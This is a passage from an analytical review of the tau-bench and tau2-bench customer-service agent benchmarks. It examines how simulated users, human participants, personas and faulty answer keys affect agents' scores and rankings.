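| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.0 | 51.0 | 44.0 |
| o4-mini | 70.5 | 60.2 | 40.5 |

The tau2-bench paper puts o4-mini's telecom score at 42% in its introduction, but its results section describes o4-mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as all scoring around 50%. OpenAI's 40.5% in this table is less than two tasks away from 42%, so 42% is almost certainly right and "around 50%" is loose rounding. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 results match Sierra's exactly and may be copied from them, but its o4-mini result differs enough to suggest a separate run.

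GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than GPT-4.1 in telecom but lower in both older domains. With 114 tasks, a ten-point difference could partly be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a good retail agent will also be good at telecom support.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same in telecom as in airline, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k grew.

### Removing the user, or supplying the plan

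To find out why telecom was so hard, Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in two other ways.

In the *no-user* test, the agent operates the phone itself. It receives a ticket summarising the problem and has both its own tools and the user's. The published run of John Smith's case has eight tool calls and no conversation. A single network check shows both faults, including the invalid SIM card that the simulated user had left out of his reply.

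The *supplied-plan* test, which the paper calls "Oracle Plan", includes the user again. The agent gets the full list of tool calls that solve the task, including those the user has to make, so it only has to get the plan carried out and doesn't need to diagnose the problem.

| Model | With user | Without user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | about 52 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 42 | about 67 | 25 |

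The scores without a user are the standard scores plus the reported differences. An 18-point difference is about 21 of the 114 tasks, which is too many to be explained by chance. The seven-point difference between the two models could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that o4-mini was worse at guiding people.

Both models also did better with a supplied plan than in the standard test, and o4-mini gained more.

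Barres and colleagues' own results are evidence against their conclusion that coordination and communication are critical bottlenecks "over pure reasoning capabilities". Even without a user to guide, GPT-4.1 failed about 48% of the tasks and o4-mini about 33%. If they would also have failed those tasks with a user, most of their failures had nothing to do with the conversation. Having to guide a user still caused many additional failures.

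The researchers repeated all three tests with a different policy document. The original is a manual that explains how phone service works and lists common causes and fixes. The alternative gives more detailed troubleshooting steps for each complaint, with decision graphs. It slightly improved both models' scores in the standard and no-user tests, but lowered them when the agent was given a plan. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a second set of directions may confuse an agent that already has the exact answer.

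### Do the 18 to 25 points measure communication?

The no-user test does more than remove the conversation, so the difference doesn't measure communication alone. At least five things change at once:

| Change when the user is removed | Likely effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| It reads the phone's output directly | Helps |
| A ticket tells it who the customer is, what is wrong and when the problem counts as solved | Helps |
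| The policy says "perform" an action instead of "ask the user" to perform it | Probably small |
| It has 43 tools to choose from instead of 13 | May hurt |
| No simulated user can make a mistake | Helps |

Reading the phone directly replaces what would ordinarily count as communication, because a support agent has to ask the right questions to get the same information. The ticket also replaces some communication, since drawing out the customer's problem is part of the job, but it gives the agent additional help by clearly stating when it can stop.

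Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made errors serious enough to prevent success in three of 50 telecom conversations. In all three, the user ended the conversation by signalling a transfer to a human before the agent had made one. If that rate held across the whole test, such errors could account for up to six of the 18 points, though three cases are too few for a firm estimate.

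Other researchers have since tried to prevent this. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese language model, adds an instruction telling the telecom user not to signal a transfer until the agent has announced it. *InfoPO* (2026) has a longer rewrite, which also tells the user not to stop at a "good" connection if the instruction calls for an "excellent" one. These changes may make the test fairer, but they make the scores harder to compare with Sierra's.

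The larger number of tools has the opposite effect. An agent that has to choose among 43 tools may make mistakes it wouldn't make with 13, in which case guiding a user reduces performance by more than the measured amount.

Two extra tests would separate these effects. One would give the agent the ticket but leave the user in place. The other would replace the simulated user with a simple program that carries out each request and returns the phone's exact output. Any difference between the agent's results with that program and with a language model playing the customer would come from the wording, omissions and errors of the conversation.

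Even a clean measurement would leave out much of what makes phone support difficult. Sierra says that an agent can't just say "Turn on data roaming" but has to make sure the customer can find the setting. The simulated user turns roaming on by calling one function, so it never has to find the setting. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice.

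### Longer tasks and harder customers

Scores fell as tasks required more actions. In the standard test, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini completed almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions. Both models usually scored higher without a user, but the gap shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones.

Once the standard score is close to zero, the advantage can't be larger than the no-user score, which also fell as tasks got longer. The shrinking advantage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that guiding the user matters less in long tasks. On tasks with ten or more actions, GPT-4.1 did better than o4-mini in the no-user test, although o4-mini was ahead overall.

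Task length is also hard to separate from the type of complaint. Picture messages work only if the phone has service and mobile data, so an agent may have to fix both before it reaches the messaging fault. Every task with more than eight actions is a picture-message task. The models did worst on mobile-data and picture-message complaints, but their ranking varied with the type of complaint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than o4-mini on mobile data but worse on the simpler service problems.

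Barres and colleagues also varied the customer's personality, or *persona*. They assigned one of three settings to each task at random:

- The "easy" customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who knows the common phone functions, listens patiently and confirms each step.
- The "hard" customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Terms like "VPN" mean nothing to her, and a request to reboot the phone can make her worry about losing her photographs.
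- The third setting has no description at all.

As expected, agents tended to do better with the easy customer than with the hard one. But when the customer had no persona, they did about as badly as with the hard customer, or worse. The researchers take this as a reason to test agents with well-defined customer personas before using the agents with real people.

The design is too weak to support much of a conclusion. Each task has only one persona, so the three groups contain different tasks, about 38 in each if the split was even. At a success rate of 34%, a group of that size has a standard error of almost eight percentage points. One group may also have more of the long picture-message tasks. Running every task with all three personas would give the groups the same tasks. This would triple the cost, but at the paper's prices, one trial of each combination would still have cost only about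 $50.

### Does the difference persist in newer models?

The gap between scores with and without a user can't be as large as it originally was for the best models on these tasks. OpenAI reported a telecom score of 96.7% for GPT-5 in August 2025, two months after the benchmark's release. Even if GPT-5 solved every task without a user, its score would be only 3.3 points higher.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the no-user test with 2026 models. In their summary for ICML 2026, Barres and colleagues still give the original results, 34–49% with a drop of about 20%, and attribute them to "the best current assistants", though those were the assistants of spring 2025. Existing software can run the test, since AISBench, a third-party evaluation toolkit, offers the no-user mode alongside the standard one.

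Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that the size of the difference now depends partly on which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulated user, running each of seven models once on all 114 telecom tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 96.5% of the tasks when Gemini 3.5 Flash played the user, but 83.3% with Gemma-26B. If GPT-5.5 scored 100% without a user, having to guide one would lower its score by 3.5 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

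A new no-user test would need harder tasks than the standard set, and adding more faults may not be enough. The 114 tasks already include ten with eight or nine subtasks, and GPT-5's score implies only about four failures in total, so it must have solved most of those ten. Testing agents with customers who misread a screen, skip a step or wrongly say they have done it would probably better show whether current agents can guide someone.

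## How closely does the simulated user stand in for a real one?

The simulated user can distort a test by departing from its instruction, for example by ending the conversation before the agent has changed the order. It can also follow the instruction exactly and still behave unlike a customer, say by thanking the agent in every message. Researchers can find departures by comparing transcripts with the instructions, but they have to let people play the same customers to find out how realistic the simulator is.

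### Errors in following the instruction

Barres and colleagues checked by hand 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. Two annotators reviewed each conversation for messages in which the user broke its instruction or its general guidelines, misused a tool, or replied in an unnatural or inconsistent way. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

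| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Harmless errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The telecom row lists three critical errors and the text gives a rate of 6%, so the paper's caption for these figures is evidently wrong to state that telecom had none.

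In one retail conversation, the agent asked the customer to confirm a list of changes to an order. The simulated user told it to proceed and sent the stop signal in the same message, so the trial ended before the agent could act. In an airline conversation, the simulated user was supposed to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable. It instead let the agent search for other flights, and the agent could not have known that this went against the user's instructions.

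Omitted conditions like this one accounted for 11 of the 47 airline errors and 4 of the 20 retail errors. Together with early endings, they caused most of the critical failures. The most common errors in both domains broke conversation rules, such as turn-taking, and an agent could usually recover from them. In another 15 airline errors and 2 retail errors, the simulated user invented or misstated a detail, such as a payment method.

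In telecom, the simulated user didn't invent or omit anything. In all eight of its errors, it signaled a transfer too early. Barres and colleagues attribute the improvement to the user's tools. In retail and airline, the user's instruction has to describe in prose everything the customer knows, wants and would accept. In telecom, the user can check the phone's state with its tools, so it doesn't have to make up an answer or guess whether the problem is solved.

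The telecom instructions are also simpler, which may explain part of the difference. One airline customer, Sophia Silva, wants only the same flight she took on May 10. She'll bring a second passenger only if the total is at most $500, and she will pay only with a single travel certificate. A telecom customer mostly wants a working phone, so the model has fewer conditions to keep track of. Giving users tools in the older domains would separate the two explanations, but Barres and colleagues haven't yet tried it. The samples are also small. The drop from 20 errors in retail to eight in telecom is unlikely to be chance, but the drop from six critical errors to three could easily be.

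### How the choice of simulator changes the score

Jain and Sandhu measured the same kind of error for seven models in UserProxyBench. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each of the 375 tasks, based on the user's instruction and the general guidelines, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them. A typical criterion is that the user must not give information before the agent asks for it. Opus then graded each conversation without knowing which model had played the user. The resulting fidelity score is the share of conversations in which the user met every criterion:

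fidelity = (1/N) × Σ f_i

Here f_i is 1 if the user made no errors in conversation i and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of conversations. The score does not depend on whether the agent completed the task.

GPT-5.5 was the agent throughout, and each simulated user attempted each task once. The table shows GPT-5.5's success rate with each user, followed by that user's fidelity, both as percentages. The averages also cover the banking domain.

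| Simulated user | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average success | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.0 | 88.6 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.0 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 77.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-31B | 84.0 | 76.3 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-26B | 88.0 | 72.8 | 83.3 | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0 | 71.9 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
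| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.0 | 58.8 | 89.5 | 64.4 | 59.9 |

Changing only the simulated user moved the same agent's average score by 15 points and its retail score by almost 30. Much of this difference came from using GPT-5.4 mini as the user. Without it, the range is 12 points in airline and 17 in retail. The choice of user made little difference in banking, where GPT-5.5 completed 41–46% of the tasks.

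*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with an older agent. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Its scores with GPT-4o or Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer fell in between.

Simulated users in UserProxyBench fail most often by leaking information, with 480 recorded failures. Qwen3.6-35B opened one telecom conversation by giving the customer's name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. The model met all the criteria in only 25% of its telecom conversations. When Jain and Sandhu leave out the criteria about early disclosure, Qwen rises from sixth place to third.

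Gemma-26B falls from fourth place to last in the same comparison, so its main faults are of another kind. Besides claiming to have switched off airplane mode, it said in another run that a picture message had gone through, although its last check of the phone had shown that messaging still didn't work.

Jain and Sandhu use the term "goal deviation" for cases where the simulated user stops early, gives up or accepts an outcome its instruction forbids. They counted 134 such cases, and the agent's success rate was about 52 points lower on average when one occurred. Early disclosure lowered the success rate by only four points on average, and in many combinations of user and domain the rate rose.

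An agent's score is a poor sign of whether the simulated user is leaking information. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on telecom with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the user, but Sonnet met all the criteria for a simulated user in 47% of those conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%. Leaks still change what the test measures, because the agent can get full credit without fully diagnosing the problem itself. In successful runs with a leaking user, GPT-5.5 made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions.

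These results also complicate the case for giving the simulated user tools. All seven models had their lowest fidelity in telecom, the domain where Barres and colleagues found the fewest errors. The tools determine what happens to the phone but not what the user writes, so they may often keep the user from making things up without stopping it from volunteering its phone number. The difference could also come from stricter grading or from the models, since GPT-4.1 is not one of the seven.

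Jain and Sandhu's judge misses some errors. They compared the telecom users' tool calls with the required ones and found 54 conversations in which the user had skipped a necessary action. The judge had still passed the user on every criterion in 23 of these. Counting the missed actions would lower the telecom fidelity scores by 1 to 7 points but wouldn't change their order. Only one of the researchers checked the criteria and judgements by hand, using a small sample.

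More expensive models don't necessarily simulate users more faithfully. Gemma-31B costs under two cents per conversation and scores 84.5% on fidelity, while Sonnet 4.6 costs about 18 cents and scores 77.8%. However, fidelity measures only how well the simulated user follows the benchmark's instructions, so a high score doesn't show that it behaves like a real customer. Real customers often give their name and number before anyone asks.

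### People in the customer's role

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 adults in the United States play the customers in all 165 original tau-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered the full set, producing 495 conversations. Participants read the customer's instruction and chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

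GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose models it did better, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones.

In one retail task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier but doesn't know the order number. The transcripts show that when the agent asked for his name and zip code, the person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The return took eight turns with the person and three with GPT-4o.

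Zhou and colleagues measured such differences by searching the customers' messages for particular words and patterns. The table shows the percentage of messages that matched.

| Feature of the customer's message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite words, such as "please" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Signs of uncertainty, such as "maybe" | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| A switch to another request, such as "instead" | 8.4 | 19.1 |

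When the agent brought up the wrong reservation in an airline task, the human customer repeated "Wrong reservation". The customer simulated by GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one and told the agent to add three bags to a different trip in the meantime.

The researchers combine six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern the customer's behaviour: style, how much information each message contains, how the customer asks for clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of it. The three groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. GPT-4o mini scores 72.1 and the much more capable Claude Opus 4 scores 59.2, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a more realistic customer. GPT-4.1, the standard user in the tau2-bench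 experiments, was not among the 31 models.

After each conversation, the participants also said whether the agent had completed their task. They said it had in 70.6% of the runs that failed the benchmark, and they considered a third of the passing runs unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The benchmark's grades may still be right. The participants could chat with the agent and see traces of its tool calls, but they had no list of the correct changes, so some may not have noticed a wrong item or refund. A customer may also call a correct refusal a failure. But some of the original tasks had faulty answer keys, so the participant may have been right in those cases.

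### Differences between groups of customers

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people from several countries on 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To include easy and hard tasks, they first ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the user. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks is 50% by design.

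Each of the nine groups had about 40 participants, except the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, which had only 22. The roughly 340 participants each attempted four tasks. In the United States, the groups were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, each divided into three age ranges. The participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34.

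The calibration error in the table is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users, averaged across the six difficulty levels.

| Group | Success rate (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
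| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all American participants, the success rate was 45.2% and the calibration error was 15.1. The simulator's overall average was almost the same as the white American group's, but 11 points above the Black American group's. The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, although this figure depends on the group of 22. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

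The agent also chose the right tool but entered a wrong detail more often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, in 39% of their conversations compared with 25% for speakers of Standard American English. The study doesn't establish whether the agent misunderstood their wording or whether they described the requests differently. A benchmark with one kind of simulated customer would not reveal such a difference.

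The simulator's errors also varied with task difficulty. The agent had always failed the hardest tasks with a simulated user, but it succeeded at them in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. On the tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs, its success rate fell from 60% to 39.0% with the Americans.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Some of those tasks would probably have succeeded if the researchers had run the simulated user again. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o averaged 68% over all the retail tasks, so new runs would more likely have moved the simulated rate up towards that average.

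As in the other study, the simulator was too polite. It used polite expressions in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8% for people. Simulated and human conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per message, so checking only their length would not have revealed these differences.

Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users. When the user was human, they attributed 62% of the failures to the user and 24% to the agent. When the user was simulated, they attributed 40% to the user and 49% to the agent.

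This difference matters for both human studies because the participants were playing a role. A participant who overlooks half of an assigned request fails the task. A real customer may be vague or forget an order number, but they don't have to remember what a researcher told them to want. Some of the lower success with people may therefore come from the role-play. Zhou and colleagues tried to limit this by having GPT-5 review the conversations and keeping only those in which the participant played the part properly. That filter may also have removed some participants who behaved like the confused or careless customers a real agent would have to serve.

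### Impatient and uncooperative customers

Developers can also make the simulated user difficult on purpose. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for testing agents with simulated users who have particular traits. It reports that small shifts towards impatience, incoherence or scepticism can sharply reduce an agent's performance, even if the agent does well in the standard test.

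Tau-Trait extends tau-bench with a telehealth domain and its own telecom domain, separate from the one in tau2-bench. The telecom domain has 18 tasks and the telehealth domain has 20, according to *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That is too few to separate agents of similar ability.

Making a simulated user impatient doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. In a sample of 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues found words expressing emotion or frustration in only 1.3% of people's messages, the same rate as for an ordinary user simulated by GPT-5 mini. But their participants had nothing at stake, and a passenger whose flight home has been cancelled would probably be less calm.

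The researchers also rewrote GPT-5 mini's prompt to make the model behave more like the people in their study. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration when the agent made a mistake. The table shows the overall index and the percentage of messages with each feature.

| | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
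| Polite words | 11 | 44 | 28 |
| Signs of uncertainty | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Overall similarity to people (0–100) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the model less polite, but also far too uncertain. The model also became less emotional, despite the instruction to show frustration. Its overall similarity to people fell by six points, and the gap between the agent's success rates with this simulator and with people widened.

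Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling the simulated user to limit polite expressions to one or two per conversation. This moved the agent's results closer to its results with Black American, Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from its results with white American and Nigerian participants. The overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. The number of successes changed on 11 of the 18 tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that the prompt matters. With only five runs per task, many of those changes would have occurred even with the same prompt.

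Giving the simulated user a name and home city from a particular country also had mixed effects. It reduced calibration error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 points for Kenya and barely changed it for Nigeria. Developers can't assume that a few words about a customer's background will make the simulated user behave like customers from that background.

### Can agents be expected to cope?

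Barres and colleagues argue that dealing with a user's mistakes is part of the agent's job, as Yao and colleagues argued in the desk-lamp case. This is reasonable when the agent can detect the mistake, such as when a customer wrongly claims to have restarted the phone.

An agent can't be expected to cope with the simulated user's critical errors in the hand-checked conversations. When the user sends the stop signal along with its confirmation, the agent never gets another turn. When the user fails to ask for a human as instructed, the agent can do exactly what the user says and still fail. To cope with such mistakes, the agent would have to read an instruction that the benchmark deliberately hides from it.

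Better user models could remove some of these errors. *TRACER* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to imitate users. In one test, judges saw two conversations based on the same user profile, one with a real person and one with a simulator, and had to pick out the person. They were right in over 98% of cases when the simulator was a general-purpose model, but in 49.5% when it was the trained model, which is about what guessing would give.

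Models trained to sound human may still fail to carry out tau-bench instructions that have several conditions. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or behave like people. All four were less realistic on these tasks than the best general-purpose models, scoring from 46.9 to 67.2 on the index. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. As the agent, GPT-5.2 completed fewer tasks with these models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' poor instruction-following rather than to realistic difficulty. A lower agent score therefore isn't evidence that a simulator has become more lifelike.

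A simpler solution is for everyone to use the same simulated user with the same prompt, so that no developer can get a higher score just by choosing a more helpful customer. That protection is necessary because GPT-5.5's retail score varied by almost 30 points. The model behind the simulated user can be retired, though. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. A model with downloadable weights, such as Gemma-31B, would be easier to keep available.

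Even when all agents are tested with the same simulator, its errors may not affect them equally, as the Thinkingbox results suggest. A simulated user that volunteers information also helps an agent that asks poor questions more than it helps an agent that would have found everything out anyway.

### Do the rankings hold?

If simulated users inflated every agent's score without changing their ranking, the benchmark would still show which of two agents is better. It would also show whether new models improve on old ones, provided both faced the same simulated user. The finding that GPT-4o did much worse on airline tasks without the policy document would also hold, at least in direction, because both tests used the same simulator.

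A company still could not use the scores to work out how many customers an agent will satisfy, or to conclude that an agent is ready because it passes 95% of tasks. Results from different simulators would remain incomparable, and a correct overall ranking might not show that an agent does badly with a particular group of customers.

Neither human study tests whether agents rank in the same order with real users as with simulated ones. Seshadri and colleagues used only GPT-4o as the agent, and Zhou and colleagues used only GPT-5.2 in the conversations with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulated users kept roughly the same order of realism. This test compared simulated users rather than agents, and its human data still came from conversations with GPT-5.2.

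Agents are likely to rank in the same order with real customers when the gap between their scores is large and they were tested with the same simulator. The order is less certain when scores are close, especially if one agent relies more on cooperative customers. In Kirgis and colleagues' pressure test, for example, two agents with similar reliability scores reacted very differently to pushy customers.

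Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers could then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. With about 500 human conversations per agent, as many as GPT-5.2 had in their study, researchers could usually detect a nine-point difference between two agents' success rates, but usually not a three-point difference.

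## How many tasks and scores were wrong, and what did the corrections change?

Even with a perfect simulated user, an agent can handle a task correctly and still fail because the answer key is wrong. Three groups have checked retail or airline tasks by hand, and each found faults in at least a tenth of those it checked. The most complete audit is in Amazon's *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, December 2025), which reviewed all 165 original tasks and estimated that the faults capped an agent's score at about 70% in airline and 92% in retail.

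### Four kinds of fault

Some answer keys contain a plain mistake. In one airline task, a customer travelling with two other people wants to use several travel certificates, but each booking can include only one. The agent has to cancel the group's reservation and book each person separately. The key listed the passengers on two of the new bookings as Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson instead of Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson, so an agent that booked the right people failed the task.

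Other tasks have two acceptable outcomes, but the answer key accepts only one. When an agent cancels a retail order, it must record one of two reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". In one task the policy allowed both, but only "no longer needed" earned a pass. The grade could then depend on how the simulated user explained the request. Like the simulated user's random errors, this lowers pass^k more as k grows.

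Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In one example, the customer is supposed to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file.

A capable agent can also find a good outcome that the designers overlooked. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" the flight task by using a loophole in the customer's favour. The airline rules let a customer with a basic economy ticket pay to move to economy and then change flights. Cuadron and colleagues accept that route in one of their corrected tasks.

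The most damaging answer keys contradict the policy document. One airline customer, Ethan Martin, complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel his reservation. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key included a $150 certificate for him, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rule.

Finally, some tasks are impossible. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found two retail tasks whose answer keys required an exchange that the store's records ruled out.

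### How Amazon's corrections changed the scores

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys, added detail to the customers' instructions and released the result as tau-bench Verified. They then ran three models on both versions, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the simulated user. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
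|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

On the original airline tasks, the three models were within six points of one another and GPT-5 came last. On the corrected tasks it came first, 20 points ahead of Qwen. Answer keys that contradict the policy may explain part of the change in ranking, because they penalise the agents that follow the rules most closely.

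GPT-5 gained almost 34 points in airline. If the faults' only effect had been to cap its score at 70%, correcting them could have added at most about 30 points. The clearer instructions presumably helped with other tasks too, and some of the gain may be due to chance.

The 70% cap is a rough estimate. Cuadron and colleagues say that tau2-bench kept the faulty airline tasks, but the eight newer models in Advani's collection of tau2-bench runs completed about 78% of their airline trials. An agent can exceed the cap by happening to choose the outcome in the answer key when two are valid, or by making a mistake that matches one in the key. Sierra may also have corrected some tasks before those runs.

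The audit's appendices list 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks with corrected actions. Eight of the retail corrections could not change a grade that depends on the final database state. They remove an unnecessary calculation, replace one lookup with another, or allow the same changes in a different order. For example, if an agent cancels two orders, the records end up the same whichever one it cancels first. The other ten corrections change the expected records for about 9% of the retail tasks, which fits the estimated cap of 92%.

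The corrections also changed how much SABER, the safeguard the paper proposes, improved scores. SABER reminds the agent of the relevant rules before each change to the records, has the customer confirm the change, and trims the conversation history. It raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. For Qwen and Claude, the airline gains were larger on the corrected tasks. In retail, SABER raised Claude's score by 5.0 points on the original tasks and lowered it by 1.3 on the corrected ones. These results contradict the paper's claim that gains were "consistently larger" after the corrections.

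### Do auditors agree on which tasks are faulty?

Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty airline tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicts the policy. Another eight have ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight have errors in the database or the grading. One of the errors was in the tool for upgrading a cabin, which changed only the price.

The researchers looked first for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that more capable agents failed relatively often. They used these to write a rubric for two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received the transcript of a failed run, the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the task caused the failure. The researchers then checked every task themselves.

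The researchers learned of Amazon's audit only after finishing their own, so the two audits can be used to check each other. They agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, 20 that both list as faulty and 21 that neither does. Two unrelated lists of the same length would agree on about 25. The table compares the other three approaches with the researchers' own list.

| Approach | Tasks flagged | Flags the researchers agreed with | Share of their 25 tasks found |
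|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's audit | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The language models missed few of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged about ten that the researchers considered sound. The share of faulty tasks they found is slightly inflated because the researchers made their final list after seeing the models' flags. A developer could use a model to choose which tasks to read, but shouldn't delete every task it flags.

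Leaving out the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of less than 2% on the excluded tasks. The evidence that those tasks were faulty comes from reading them one by one and from the similar list that Amazon produced independently. The rise in the average isn't evidence of faults, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and leaving out the hardest half of any test would raise the average.

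Excluding faulty tasks instead of repairing them may make a test fairer but also easier, because some of the excluded requests may be difficult ones. Cuadron and colleagues kept all 50 airline tasks, so their corrected set still includes difficult requests that originally had wrong answer keys.

Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page of the university's public leaderboard for agents, lists 24 of the original airline tasks as faulty, the same number as Amazon's audit, which it cites. Princeton HAL uses the remaining 26 for its main results, in which 13 agents score between 32.1% and 83.1%. If the 24 are the ones Amazon found, Kirgis and colleagues would consider five of the remaining 26 faulty too. Faults in those five tasks may explain some of the best agent's failures, but five tasks are too few to explain the 51-point gap between the best and worst agents.

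### Corrections that are themselves in doubt

The auditors disagree about whether a customer can exchange an item for an identical one. Cuadron and colleagues found three retail answer keys that included such an exchange, one of them on Mei Davis's order. They pointed out that the policy requires a different variant of the product, and changed the keys to match. Yano and colleagues later found three retail tasks that required the agent to refuse an identical exchange. They decided that the policy didn't state this rule, and changed the tasks to allow the exchange.

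These are probably the same three tasks. If so, Amazon's version changed the expected outcome from an identical item to a different one, and the Japanese version changed it from a refusal back to an identical item. A customer whose new chair arrives broken would normally want the same chair again. The policy should state whether an exchange covers this, because changing only the answer key leaves the agent to guess.

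One of Amazon's airline corrections looks like a mistake. It appears to concern Raj Sanchez, who claims that a representative has already approved his cancellation. Under the original key, the agent had to leave his reservation unchanged, but under the corrected one it has to look up the reservation and cancel it based on his claim. If that claim were enough, any customer could get around the cancellation rules by making it. In the runs that Cao and colleagues examined, an agent still had to leave his reservation unchanged to pass.

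In another airline task, a customer has duplicate flights, and the original key included cancelling one of them. Cuadron and colleagues objected that the agent should first ask which one to cancel, so they removed the cancellation from the key, leaving only lookups. But if the customer then chooses a flight and the agent cancels it, the final records won't match the new key. The correction works only if the customer's instruction also leads to no cancellation.

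Scores on a corrected set depend on how the correctors read the policy, and in these cases their reading is open to question. A higher score after correction is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

### The tau3-bench fixes and the faults that remained

Many of the corrections in Sierra's tau3-bench came from tau2-bench Verified, a related set from Amazon. According to Sierra, the changes fix wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and bring the grading closer to the policy and the tools' behaviour. Sierra's announcement doesn't include the number of changed tasks or any scores from before and after the corrections.

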